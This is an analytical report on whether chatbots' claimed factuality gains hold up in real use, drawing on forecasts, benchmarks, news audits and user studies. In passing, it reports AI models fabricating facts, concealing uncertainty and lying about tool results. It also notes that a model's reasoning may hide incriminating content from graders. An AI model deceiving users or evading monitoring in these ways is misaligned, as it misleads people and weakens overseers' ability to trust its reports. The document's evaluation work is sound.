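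The simulation had more trouble beating the much simpler forecast that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, it scored better than that forecast on 11 of 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. It scored better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the other 9. A developer doesn't know beforehand which behaviours will change, so it can't use the simulation for those and last year's rate for the rest. The forecasts registered before the release didn't clearly beat the no-change assumption or the challenging prompts.

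### The two labels closest to factuality

The paper's label for "fabricated facts" applies when a model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates that it isn't. "Concealed uncertainty" means presenting uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete. A third label, "lying about tools", covers misreported or invented tool results, such as a search that never happened. The table gives the number of labelled replies per 100,000:

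| Label | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | Too low by a factor of 2.5 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | Too high by a factor of 1.4 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Almost exact |

The forecast implied that fabricated facts would fall by about half from GPT-5.2's real rate, but they rose by 20%. It also implied that concealed uncertainty would rise by 39%, but that rate hardly changed. For both labels, assuming no change would have been more accurate. The simulation was much more accurate for lying about tools, where it predicted that the rate would triple.

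Without the label for fabricated facts, the simulation's average score would have been slightly better than the no-change forecast's. The researchers had also registered the wrong GPT-5.2 rate for that label, 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look much worse than it was. They found the mistake after seeing the results, then corrected and disclosed it, even though the correction counted against their method.

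Deployment Simulation forecasts how often a model will show certain undesired behaviours. It doesn't test whether the factuality gains OpenAI announced, a 37.3% reduction on flagged conversations and a 52.5% reduction in wrong claims on high-stakes prompts, also occur in everyday use.

The labels measure something different from those figures because they depend on the model's reasoning as well as its reply. If a model writes that the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1933 and nothing in its reasoning suggests otherwise, the reply is wrong but contains no fabricated fact in the paper's sense. If the reasoning shows that the model was guessing, the reply could count as concealing uncertainty even if the guess is right. The grader found fabricated facts in about 0.3% of GPT-5.2's real replies, while 5.8% of the same model's answers in OpenAI's factuality test contained a major error. That test used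 different prompts, probably with more facts to get wrong, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The difference in rates therefore suggests that in most factual errors, nothing in the reasoning contradicts the false claim.

### The forecasts for GPT-5.6

OpenAI used the method in its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6. It replayed conversations from GPT-5.5 with both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, then compared the two simulations. If the simulation exaggerates some behaviour equally for both models, the exaggeration cancels out.

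OpenAI forecast that Sol in ChatGPT would show 10% less concealed uncertainty and about 30% fewer false claims of having finished work. The card also mentions increases, apparently including one in fabricated facts. OpenAI didn't consider these increases particularly risky because fabricated facts are rare and the grader for that label "is known to have lower precision". This means a larger share of the replies it flags are false alarms, which distort a rate most when the behaviour is rare.

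The forecast for concealed uncertainty is encouraging but weak evidence. When OpenAI compared simulated GPT-5.5 conversations with real ones, the median error for this group of behaviours was a factor of 1.5, much larger than the predicted 10% change. Comparing two simulations removes only the error they share. The paper's good record of predicting the direction of change covers only much larger changes, of at least a factor of 1.5. OpenAI also called changes significant at the 10% level without correcting for the number of behaviours it tested. With nine behaviours, as in the paper's group of dishonest and otherwise misaligned ones, about one would appear significant by chance even if nothing had changed.

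The forecast is consistent with Sol's slightly lower error rate on flagged conversations, but neither result confirms the other, because a model could express uncertainty more often and still make as many errors.

OpenAI has had little chance to build a track record with these forecasts. By July, it had changed the simulation so much that it couldn't fairly compare the real rates with its forecasts for GPT-5.5, which included an apparent increase in fabricated facts. It promised to prioritize such comparisons. In September, the GPT-6 Astra card included a simulation of coding work inside OpenAI but none of ChatGPT conversations.

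### What a replay leaves out

A replayed conversation stops after one reply, so, as in any offline test, the user can't react to the new answer. In the Lisbon example, GPT-5.2 might also have named the wrong museum earlier in the conversation, and the new model would have to answer a question based on that mistake. If the user had talked to the new model from the start, they might never have asked that question. In early experiments, OpenAI simulated several turns and found that this didn't meaningfully improve its forecasts. That is reassuring about the behaviours OpenAI tracks, but factual errors may accumulate differently because later answers often depend on earlier ones.

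People also ask different things at different times. Students bring homework during term, and a new feature can attract a new kind of request. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a behaviour often varied more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next, though changes to the model's instructions during those weeks may explain part of this. So if ChatGPT's real error rate falls after a release, the new model isn't necessarily the reason. Giving the old and new models the same conversations better measures how much the model itself improved, while recent real traffic is better for estimating how many errors remain.

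To find out how much the changing mix of conversations mattered, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 twice, once with conversations from GPT-5.2 and once with conversations from GPT-5.4. They then compared the second simulation with GPT-5.4's real replies. Most of the largest errors arose because the simulation ran under different conditions from ChatGPT, not because the conversations had changed. If the conditions had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers attribute the mismatch mainly to technical differences that they have since fixed.

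Tools are harder to reproduce, especially for factual questions. If someone asked in March who was leading an election count, a search in April would find the final result. The new model could then look more accurate than it would have been on the day, or the grader could mark an answer wrong because it was out of date. A developer could save the search results from the original conversation, but this doesn't help if the new model searches for something else. For coding, OpenAI has another model imitate the tools' responses, using the original conversation and a copy of the files. That would be risky in a factuality test, since the imitating model could make up a source.

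The sample excludes conversations in which, for example, a tenant uploads a lease and asks about the notice period, or a company uses ChatGPT for legal research. Error rates in these conversations could be higher or lower than average.

The main problem with forecasting rare errors is sample size. With 700,000 replies, a rate of 322 per 100,000 produces about 2,250 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about 4%. A rate of 4.6 per 100,000, which the researchers found for extremism, produces about 32 cases, enough to estimate the rate only to within about 35%. OpenAI doesn't expect to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a model recommends a dangerous dose that rarely, the simulation will probably miss it, although such an error could do more harm than thousands of wrong dates.

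Finally, a forecast can include only the errors that the grader notices. If the grader misses the same errors before and after release, the forecast will look accurate even though the predicted and measured rates are both too low. Reading the model's reasoning helps the grader detect fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty, but only if the reasoning reveals them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information than its predecessor's. If the grader finds fewer of either problem, the model could therefore have become more honest, or its reasoning could have become less informative.

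OpenAI could avoid this last problem by forecasting factual errors directly. It already has a grader that extracts claims and checks them on the web, and could run this grader on a random sample of replayed conversations before release and of real ones afterwards. If 5% of replies contain an error, a random sample of only 10,000 would estimate the rate to within about 0.4 percentage points, apart from the grader's own mistakes. Publishing both rates would show whether errors had fallen in real use, whether they had fallen by as much as forecast, and how common they still were.

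### Can outsiders repeat the test?

Outsiders can't see ChatGPT's private traffic, but they can use WildChat, a set of about a million conversations from people who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share their chats. Williams and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 of these conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. About 64% of the time, the WildChat forecasts were correct about which of two models would behave better, compared with 50% for guessing.

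That is a good result for conversations two or three years old, but the result is weaker for the labels closest to factuality. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) place fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty and lying about tools in a group of six behaviours that they associate with longer tasks and tool use. Forecasts for this group were much less accurate than for the rest. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used have one or two user messages, and 3% are only a greeting, so they have little in common with a long research session in today's ChatGPT.

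Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for dishonest and otherwise misaligned behaviours rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled. This makes sense because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the reasoning behind it expressed doubt.

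Factual errors should be easier for outsiders to measure in this respect, since anyone can check a date or a citation without knowing how the model arrived at it. WildChat also lets outsiders give the same conversations to different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 15 models from four companies, but they used GPT-5.4 to flag any misaligned behaviour, not to check facts. An outside group could replace that grader with one that checks claims. The group would still need the developer's help to learn how closely the results match real use, and it would have to watch for models trained on WildChat, such as Chen and colleagues'.

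## Do outside tests of open-ended conversation find the same gains?

Outsiders can't run OpenAI's private tests, but they can write their own conversations and compare how often old and new models make errors in them. For example, HalluHard, which Fan and colleagues released in February 2026, includes GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI also compared in private. GPT-5.2 did better on HalluHard too, but both models' error rates were dozens of times higher than in OpenAI's test.

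### Three questions in a row, with sources

HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each about legal cases, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 about programming. Most of the legal ones come from an earlier study of AI tools for lawyers. GPT-5-mini wrote the research questions from paper abstracts and the medical ones from published guidelines, and experts reviewed the whole set. The questions call for explanations rather than single facts. One is about how survival analysis, a branch of statistics, deals with incomplete observations.

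After each of the first two answers, another language model reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question, so every conversation contains three answers. The model being tested builds on its own earlier answers, whereas in OpenAI's replays of old ChatGPT conversations, the earlier answers come from a different model. Each question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

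To save money, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions each in law, research and medicine, and all 200 in coding. They checked up to five randomly chosen claims per answer, or at most 1,500 per subject. A claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't exist or doesn't fully support it. For coding, they judged whole answers, which fail if they include an invented package or function. The average therefore combines three claim-level rates with one response-level rate:

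| Model | Average | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 52.8% | 91.1% | 92.8% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | 46.4% | 79.4% | 72.7% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 64.8% | 46.9% | 87.3% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8% | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, with search | 38.2% | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
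| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 30.2% | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |

Without search, the average rate fell by 18% from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, and by 17% between their thinking versions. It fell in every subject for both versions, by 12% to 29%. Most subjects had only 100 conversations, so any one of these differences could be partly luck, but a fall in all eight comparisons is good evidence that the newer model is more reliable on this kind of task.

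The remaining error rates are much higher than those on easier tests. On LongFact, where the subjects are well documented, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* shows rates as low as about 1%. On HalluHard's legal, research and medical questions, GPT-5-thinking's rates were between 47% and 87%. A student who relied on the 1% figure would greatly underestimate how often GPT-5 gets a cited claim wrong.

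Search made a bigger difference than the new model. It lowered GPT-5.2-thinking's average by 29% and Claude Opus 4.5's by half, which reversed their ranking. On research questions, the share of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims with a bad reference fell from 28% to 6%, but the share with content that the source didn't support fell only from 74% to 52%. The second drop may have been smaller partly because the models couldn't open PDFs directly from the links they found, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs.

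With search, GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse on law and Claude did slightly worse on coding, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

### Later answers and longer reasoning

In law, research and medicine, error rates went up as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own mistakes, since they often saw the same false citation come back in a later answer. They counted these repeats for the research questions:

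| Model | Incorrect references in the first answers | Repeated later | Share repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 223 | 21 | 9% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 152 | 19 | 13% |

GPT-5.2 gave 44% fewer incorrect references than GPT-5 in its first answers, but it repeated about twice as many of them in later answers. The thinking versions of the two models repeated similar numbers of incorrect references, so this isn't a general trend in newer models. SimpleQA and LongFact can't detect this kind of error because each of their prompts stands alone.

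Repeated references probably explain only part of the rise, since most incorrect references never reappeared. Follow-up questions may also ask for finer details, which are harder to get right. In coding, however, the error rate fell in later answers. Fan and colleagues suggest that programming conversations tend to narrow from "build this" to "fix this function", which gives the model fewer chances to make things up.

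More reasoning had mixed effects. These are the error rates on legal questions, without search:

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | Not tested |
| Low | 28.8% | 46.2% |
| Medium | 33.5% | 44.7% |
| High | 25.7% | 44.8% |

Turning reasoning on lowered GPT-5.2's error rate by 38%, but the next reasoning level up seemed to raise it again. That increase may not be real. If the claims were independent, the increase would be statistically significant (z = 2.7). But each conversation supplied up to 15 claims, and with a correlation of 0.1 between errors in the same conversation, z falls to about 1.8.

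Extra effort made no clear difference to Claude's error rate, although the number of different sources it cited rose from 734 at low effort to 1,073 at high effort. Fan and colleagues think the longer, more detailed answers may cancel out some of the benefit of reasoning.

The effort settings also complicate comparisons between companies. Fan and colleagues ran each model at its default effort setting, which was medium for GPT-5.2-thinking and high for Claude. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's lead over Claude grew from 11 points at those settings to 19 with both at high effort.

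### Reasons to doubt the high error rates

HalluHard was designed to stay difficult as models improved, so its error rates were bound to be higher than in ordinary use. But its questions are not all obscure. Half of the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations, and the example about survival analysis could appear in a first statistics course. Much of the difficulty seems to come from giving detailed answers and citing a source for each detail.

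In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, the models were more likely to decline a question about an invented paper or artwork than one about a real but little-known one. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training data usually contains some trace of the real item, which makes the model more likely to guess. A test that measures abstention only with made-up subjects could therefore make a model look more cautious than it is in everyday use.

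HalluHard's legal conversations require the model to end every sentence that relies on an outside source with a citation, which few people ask of a chatbot. Without search, the model has to recall case names, dates and page numbers from memory, which is a poor way to use a chatbot. The results with search are a better guide to ChatGPT, where search is on by default. Even with search, GPT-5.2-thinking's hallucination rate averaged 46% across the three subjects with claim-level rates, compared with 0.8% of claims in OpenAI's own test with search.

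Those two percentages measure different things, because an unsupported claim isn't always false. One of HalluHard's legal questions is about a mechanic accused of assault who told a witness, the night before the alleged crime, that he was going to visit his mother in a distant city. A model might correctly explain why a court could hear this as evidence of his intentions, but give the wrong year for the case it cites. The grader's instructions count that as a hallucination, and they also reject a claim if the source supports only part of it. A lawyer would want to know about both problems, but neither would necessarily mislead someone who only wants to know the rule.

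The grader can also be too lenient. It checks only claims that come with a citation, so a false statement without one doesn't affect the score. A cited claim can also match its source and still be false because the source is wrong. HalluHard's rates therefore don't put a firm upper or lower limit on the share of statements that are false.

The grader's mistakes are a smaller concern. The grader, GPT-5-mini, agreed with human checkers on about 88% of judgements about whether a source supported a claim, so its errors are unlikely to explain most of the gap between 46% and 0.8%. It might have favoured other OpenAI models, but Claude had the lowest average with search.

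In legal conversations, the simulated user has instructions to ask natural, specific questions that follow from the discussion, but a real client might paste in a letter from a landlord, change the subject, or object that a case doesn't exist. Some of these would make the model's task easier and others harder, so it is unclear whether the simulation raises or lowers the error rates.

Most of these problems affect the old and new models alike, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than either model's error rate. An exception is a change in citation style. If a new model started adding page numbers to its citations, the strict grader could mark it down because it had more details to get wrong.

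### Questions that real users asked

Other researchers have taken their test topics from real conversations instead of inventing them. For *WildHallucinations* (2024), Zhao, Goyal and colleagues collected nearly 8,000 names of people, places and things from WildChat, then asked models to describe each one. This improved on tests that ask for biographies of famous people, since about half the names had no Wikipedia page, and models made more errors about those. Outsiders can also give the same names to any new model, as Chen and colleagues did to test their training method. But describing a town is a different task from answering the user's original question, which may have been about parking permits there.

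*HaluEval-Wild* (2024) keeps the users' own requests. They come from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people chose to share, and were selected because Alpaca, a weak early model, did badly on them. Like a flagged set, they are therefore a collection of past failures. This selection is less of a problem when comparing two current models, since neither is Alpaca, but it still makes the requests harder than average.

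Its reference answers have aged less well. GPT-4 wrote them with the help of search results, and it is now far behind the best models. A new model could lose marks for correcting one of GPT-4's mistakes or for knowing about something that happened later. Anyone using the benchmark to measure a gain in 2026 would first need to check the reference answers again.

AuthenHallu, from October 2025, is closer still to everyday use because it contains answers that people actually received. It labels 800 question-answer pairs from 400 real dialogues and finds hallucinations in 31% of the pairs. The rate was 60% for questions about maths and numbers. HalluHard leaves out arithmetic mistakes because Fan and colleagues treat them as reasoning errors rather than hallucinations, though the distinction probably doesn't matter to someone who gets the wrong total for a household budget.

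AuthenHallu contains recorded answers, so its 31% error rate describes only the models that gave them and can't show whether later models improved. Researchers could test for improvement by giving the same questions to an old and a new model and labeling both sets of answers. If the old model's error rate were 31%, about 800 answers from each model would give an 80% chance of detecting a 20% relative reduction. Current models would probably have lower error rates, so a test of them would need more answers.

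### Repeated tests of the products themselves

Benchmarks usually test a model through its API, without the hidden instructions and search system of the product that most people use. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, tested the products directly. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 core news questions that had come from real audiences. They rated 2,709 answers.

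The headline figure of 45% counts answers with at least one significant issue, which includes much more than factual errors. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%. Significant problems with accuracy, including altered quotations, affected 20% of answers, with all four assistants between 18% and 22%. Some errors were basic. When asked who the Pope was, Copilot named Francis and gave the date of his death in the same answer.

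Error rates depended heavily on the question. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A chatbot could therefore improve a great deal on settled facts without becoming much safer to rely on for developing news.

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, so the EBU report can compare the BBC's own results over six months:

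| Significant issue | December 2024 (362 answers) | May and June 2025 (237 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Missing context | 22% | 13% |
| Confusing opinion with fact | 12% | 3% |

The fall in issues of any kind is unlikely to be due to chance (z of about 3.4), but the fall in accuracy problems could be (z of about 1.6). These calculations treat the answers as independent, although the journalists asked all four assistants the same questions.

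The study also can't link the improvement to a particular model. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o both times, and its accuracy didn't improve. Gemini improved most, with accuracy problems falling from 46% to 25%, but the report doesn't specify which model Gemini used in the first round. The BBC switched from paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity to free ones, which could have hidden some progress.

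The broadcasters have an interest in the outcome, since they want more control over how AI companies use their journalism. They also asked the assistants to use a broadcaster's own sources where possible. Few users would do this, and it could make sourcing errors more likely. But journalists are well placed to notice when a chatbot has misquoted their own articles, and the report includes many examples that readers can check.

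NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found the opposite trend in a series of tests cited in the EBU report. Chatbots declined to answer 31% of its questions in August 2024 and none in August 2025, while the rate of false information in their answers nearly doubled. NewsGuard connects the two changes, explaining that chatbots stopped declining to answer as they gained live web search. Search greatly improves accuracy on SimpleQA, but on contested news it can apparently also lead a chatbot to repeat a falsehood when it would once have declined to answer.

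Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reported in July that 10% of respondents to a Reuters Institute survey used chatbots for news, up from 7% the year before. For chatbot accuracy, it still cited the results from 2025, which predate GPT-5 and so can't be used to check any of the gains that OpenAI announced for GPT-5 or later models.

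Other tests, from 2026, are more recent but don't measure change over time. NPR and NewsGuard put false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia to popular chatbots and search engines. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to spread them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse. Comparing chatbots with search engines is useful because many people would otherwise have used a search engine, not last year's chatbot.

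*Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that state facts correctly but fail on context and judgement, in ways that can lend credibility to conspiracy theories. A grader that checks claims one at a time would have trouble detecting these failures.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has started a series that could eventually measure change well. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact staff asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, but some presented outdated information as current or described rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

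Asking the same questions every day can separate a real improvement from a lucky answer. If a chatbot is wrong about asylum support on one day in five, one test before an update and one after could easily suggest a gain or decline that never happened. Ten weeks of answers would show how often the chatbot is wrong, and a lasting change that began on the day of an update would be hard to dismiss as chance. But the test covers only 22 questions, each asked 70 times, so a gain on them might not extend to others.

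### Internal and outside gains side by side

HalluHard's published results don't cover OpenAI's largest claimed gains of 2026, because the newest model in them came out in December 2025. Artificial Analysis has tested newer models on AA-Omniscience, but that benchmark tests factual knowledge rather than conversation. Three older comparisons have both an internal and an outside result. The citation results come from Asai, and the internal rates for GPT-5.2 Thinking and its predecessor come from Lyubimova's report in Aigazine.

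| Models compared | Wrong claims in OpenAI's test, with search | Outside result, without search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 12.9% to 9.6% (26% lower) | Wrong citations: about 78% to 39% (50% lower) |
| GPT-5 without and with long reasoning | 9.6% to 4.5% (53% lower) | HalluHard average: 71.8% to 64.8% (10% lower) |
| GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking | 1.1% to 0.8% (27% lower) | HalluHard average: 64.8% to 53.8% (17% lower) |

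The direction is the same in all three rows, but the outside gain can be much larger or much smaller than the internal one. Some of the pairs don't match exactly. OpenAI's 9.6% is for gpt-5-main, while Asai may have used the reasoning version of GPT-5, for which the internal reduction from GPT-4o was 65%. Fan and colleagues tested GPT-5 with reasoning switched off, which may not be the same as gpt-5-main.

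The last row is the fairest comparison, since both tests include the thinking versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. Whether the gain looks smaller outside OpenAI depends on how it is measured. On the outside test, the average share of unsupported claims in law, research and medicine fell from 72.7% with GPT-5 Thinking to 60.9% with GPT-5.2 Thinking, a relative reduction of only 16%. But the number of unsupported claims for every supported one fell from about 2.7 to about 1.6, a reduction of 41%. In OpenAI's test, both calculations give 27%, because nearly all the claims were correct to begin with. A modest relative reduction on a very hard test can therefore represent as much progress as a larger one on an easy test.

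Search is the most important remaining difference. HalluHard includes GPT-5.2 Thinking with search but not GPT-5 Thinking with search, so its results don't show whether the newer model also became better at finding and reading sources. Rerunning GPT-5 Thinking with search would answer that question and require only the public prompts and API access.

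## Do people who use the chatbots end up with more accurate answers?

The tests so far grade what a model writes, but a person still has to ask the question, read the answer and decide what to believe. Someone with a sudden, severe headache might not think to mention a stiff neck, or might read "this could be a migraine" and skip the line about going to hospital. A more accurate model helps that person only if the gain in accuracy isn't lost when they ask the question or read the answer.

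### Ten medical scenarios and three chatbots

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested both steps with 1,298 adults in the UK. Participants read one or two of ten scenarios about everyday health problems. For each, they chose a level of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

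The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites. Each group gave 600 answers between August and October 2024. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
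| Model mentions one while talking to a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Person names one afterwards | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Person chooses the right level of care | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot chose the right care about as often as the control group but named a relevant condition less often. The control group's odds of naming one were 76% higher, which implies that nearly half of its answers included a relevant condition.

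On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 26 percentage points less often in conversation than when they saw the whole scenario. The rate fell by at least a further 34 points between the chatbots' suggestions and people's final answers. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read, 16 began with a message that left out important details, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. Small differences in wording could also change the advice substantially. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

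The second loss of accuracy came when people chose among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots named 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of those were on the doctors' list. People then named 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were on the list, so they chose only slightly better than at random. A lower hallucination rate might not help much with this. "This could be a migraine" is true of many headaches, so a grader that checks claims one at a time would probably pass it, even if the person needed an ambulance.

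The fall from about 95% to under 35% probably exaggerates the problem. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so a model that named five conditions had more chances to be right than a person who named one. The fall was smaller for the level of care, which has only one right answer. The participants were also imagining their symptoms. Real patients would know their symptoms better and might try harder, though they might also be frightened or in pain.

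The differences between the models are more informative about whether gains carry over. When tested without users, GPT-4o chose the right level of care 16 percentage points more often than Llama 3. When people used the chatbots, each group was within about two points of the control group, judging by the study's test statistics, so GPT-4o's lead over Llama 3 was at most about four points. Groups of 600 answers are too small to detect a difference of a few points reliably, but a 16-point lead would have been obvious.

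An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the models now behind ChatGPT are significantly better at health questions than the one in the study. According to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), the spokesperson cited internal data showing that many new models were far less likely to hallucinate or to make errors in potentially urgent situations. That may well be true, and GPT-4o is out of date. But the internal data measure the models' errors, while much of the accuracy lost in the study was lost after the chatbot had mentioned the right condition. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether people using them will.

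Newer models seem to cope well with the way patients write. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five of them, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They chose the right level of urgency 70% of the time when the messages read like a patient's, and 64% of the time in an exam-like format. No patients took part, so the test can't show what real patients would have left out of their messages or how they would have acted on the answers.

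### Exam questions in conversation

Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) compared a strong model with a weak one more directly in *ChatBench*. They asked people to answer 396 multiple-choice questions about maths, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used benchmark, with help from either GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. Participants could ask the chatbot whatever they liked and earned ten cents for each correct answer.

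When the researchers gave the models the full questions and let them answer freely, GPT-4o scored 25 points higher than Llama. The lead shrank to 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot, and to 5 points when they tried each question themselves first. So the gap between the two models' users was between a fifth and about a third of the gap between the models alone.

The models' scores also poorly predicted which questions people would get right. The correlation between a model's accuracy on a question and its users' accuracy was about 0.45. If people with a chatbot had performed like the chatbot alone, the correlation would have been around 0.9. Only 34% of conversations resembled a benchmark test, with the person asking nearly the exact question, getting an answer and submitting it.

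Most of the loss in accuracy here happened before the model answered. The researchers looked at over 300 conversations in which people gave a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always got right by itself. GPT-4o had given them the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. In the rest, it had given a wrong answer or no clear one, often because the person had asked a related but different question or had left out a number. In the medical study, more of the loss came after the model answered, perhaps because a list of possible conditions is harder to use than a single answer to a maths problem.

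The chatbots still helped far more than they hurt. Among people who answered each question first without the chatbot and then with it, 54% of wrong answers became right and 10% of right answers became wrong. This result fits the wider evidence better than the medical study's does. The review *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes, mostly from tests of older systems, that people with AI generally do better than people alone, but not always better than the AI alone.

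In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalysed the ChatBench data, adjusting for question difficulty and each person's ability. GPT-4o improved people's accuracy by 24 points and Llama by 16, with overlapping margins of error, although GPT-4o alone was 32 points more accurate than Llama alone (71% against 39%). Llama helped people even though it was less accurate than they were working alone (55.5%).

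Riedl and Weidmann found that people with GPT-4o beat GPT-4o alone, but Chang and colleagues found that people with GPT-4o did significantly worse than the model alone on maths when it could answer freely. The papers probably use different scores for the models alone, since the gap between the models is 32 points in one and 25 in the other. In both papers, the gap narrows a lot once people are involved.

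In theory, a better model can make its users less accurate. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) shows that this can happen when people treat a chatbot's answer as independent evidence even though it is based on the same information as their own belief. For example, someone who has read a popular myth might ask a chatbot trained on the same web pages, then take its agreement as confirmation. If a new model adds mostly information that the person already has, the main effect is that the person counts more of that information twice.

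### Can simulated users replace people?

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often have a language model play the user, as HalluHard does for its follow-up questions. Bean and colleagues tried this by telling a model to act as a patient without medical knowledge in each of their scenarios. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than the real participants, and chose the right level of care 57% of the time. They were also much too consistent, since in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right care or none did. How often they named a relevant condition in a given scenario was unrelated to how often people did.

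Chang and colleagues compared three ways of predicting how accurately people would answer a question with a chatbot's help:

| Method | Correlation for GPT-4o users | Correlation for Llama users |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model the question directly | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulate a user | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulate a user after training on real conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The untrained simulator was a worse predictor of people's results than asking the model the question directly, with no simulated user. It rarely made the mistakes people make, so it greatly overestimated how well they would do. Training it on conversations from the study made it the best predictor of the three, though for Llama it was only slightly better than asking directly. A developer would therefore need real conversations before it could trust simulated ones.

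Simulated users also make a chatbot's job easier in customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), AI agents completed 63.6% of tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated users volunteered all the relevant information at the start and tolerated the agents' mistakes. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found polite phrases in 39% of simulated users' messages and 20% of real users' messages. *SimulatorArena* (2025), based on 909 conversations between people and nine models, also found simulated users too wordy and polite.

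Newer models still don't simulate users accurately. According to *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), real people reveal 56% of what they want in their first message, while GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reveal much more when they play the user, then keep repeating it. The simulator UserLM-2.0 came closer to real conversations. Missing details caused many of the failures in the medical study, so a test with simulated users could easily overlook such failures.

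A simulated user may still show which of two models is more accurate, because it makes the task equally easy for both. But it is poorly suited to estimating how much of the gain people will notice.

### Do people catch the remaining errors?

To test what people do with a chatbot's wrong answers, Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning puzzles and an optional chatbot with hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. Accuracy was 25 points higher than among people who had no chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had misled them.

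People usually followed the chatbot's advice even when it was wrong. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that the 359 participants in the first experiment followed the advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong.

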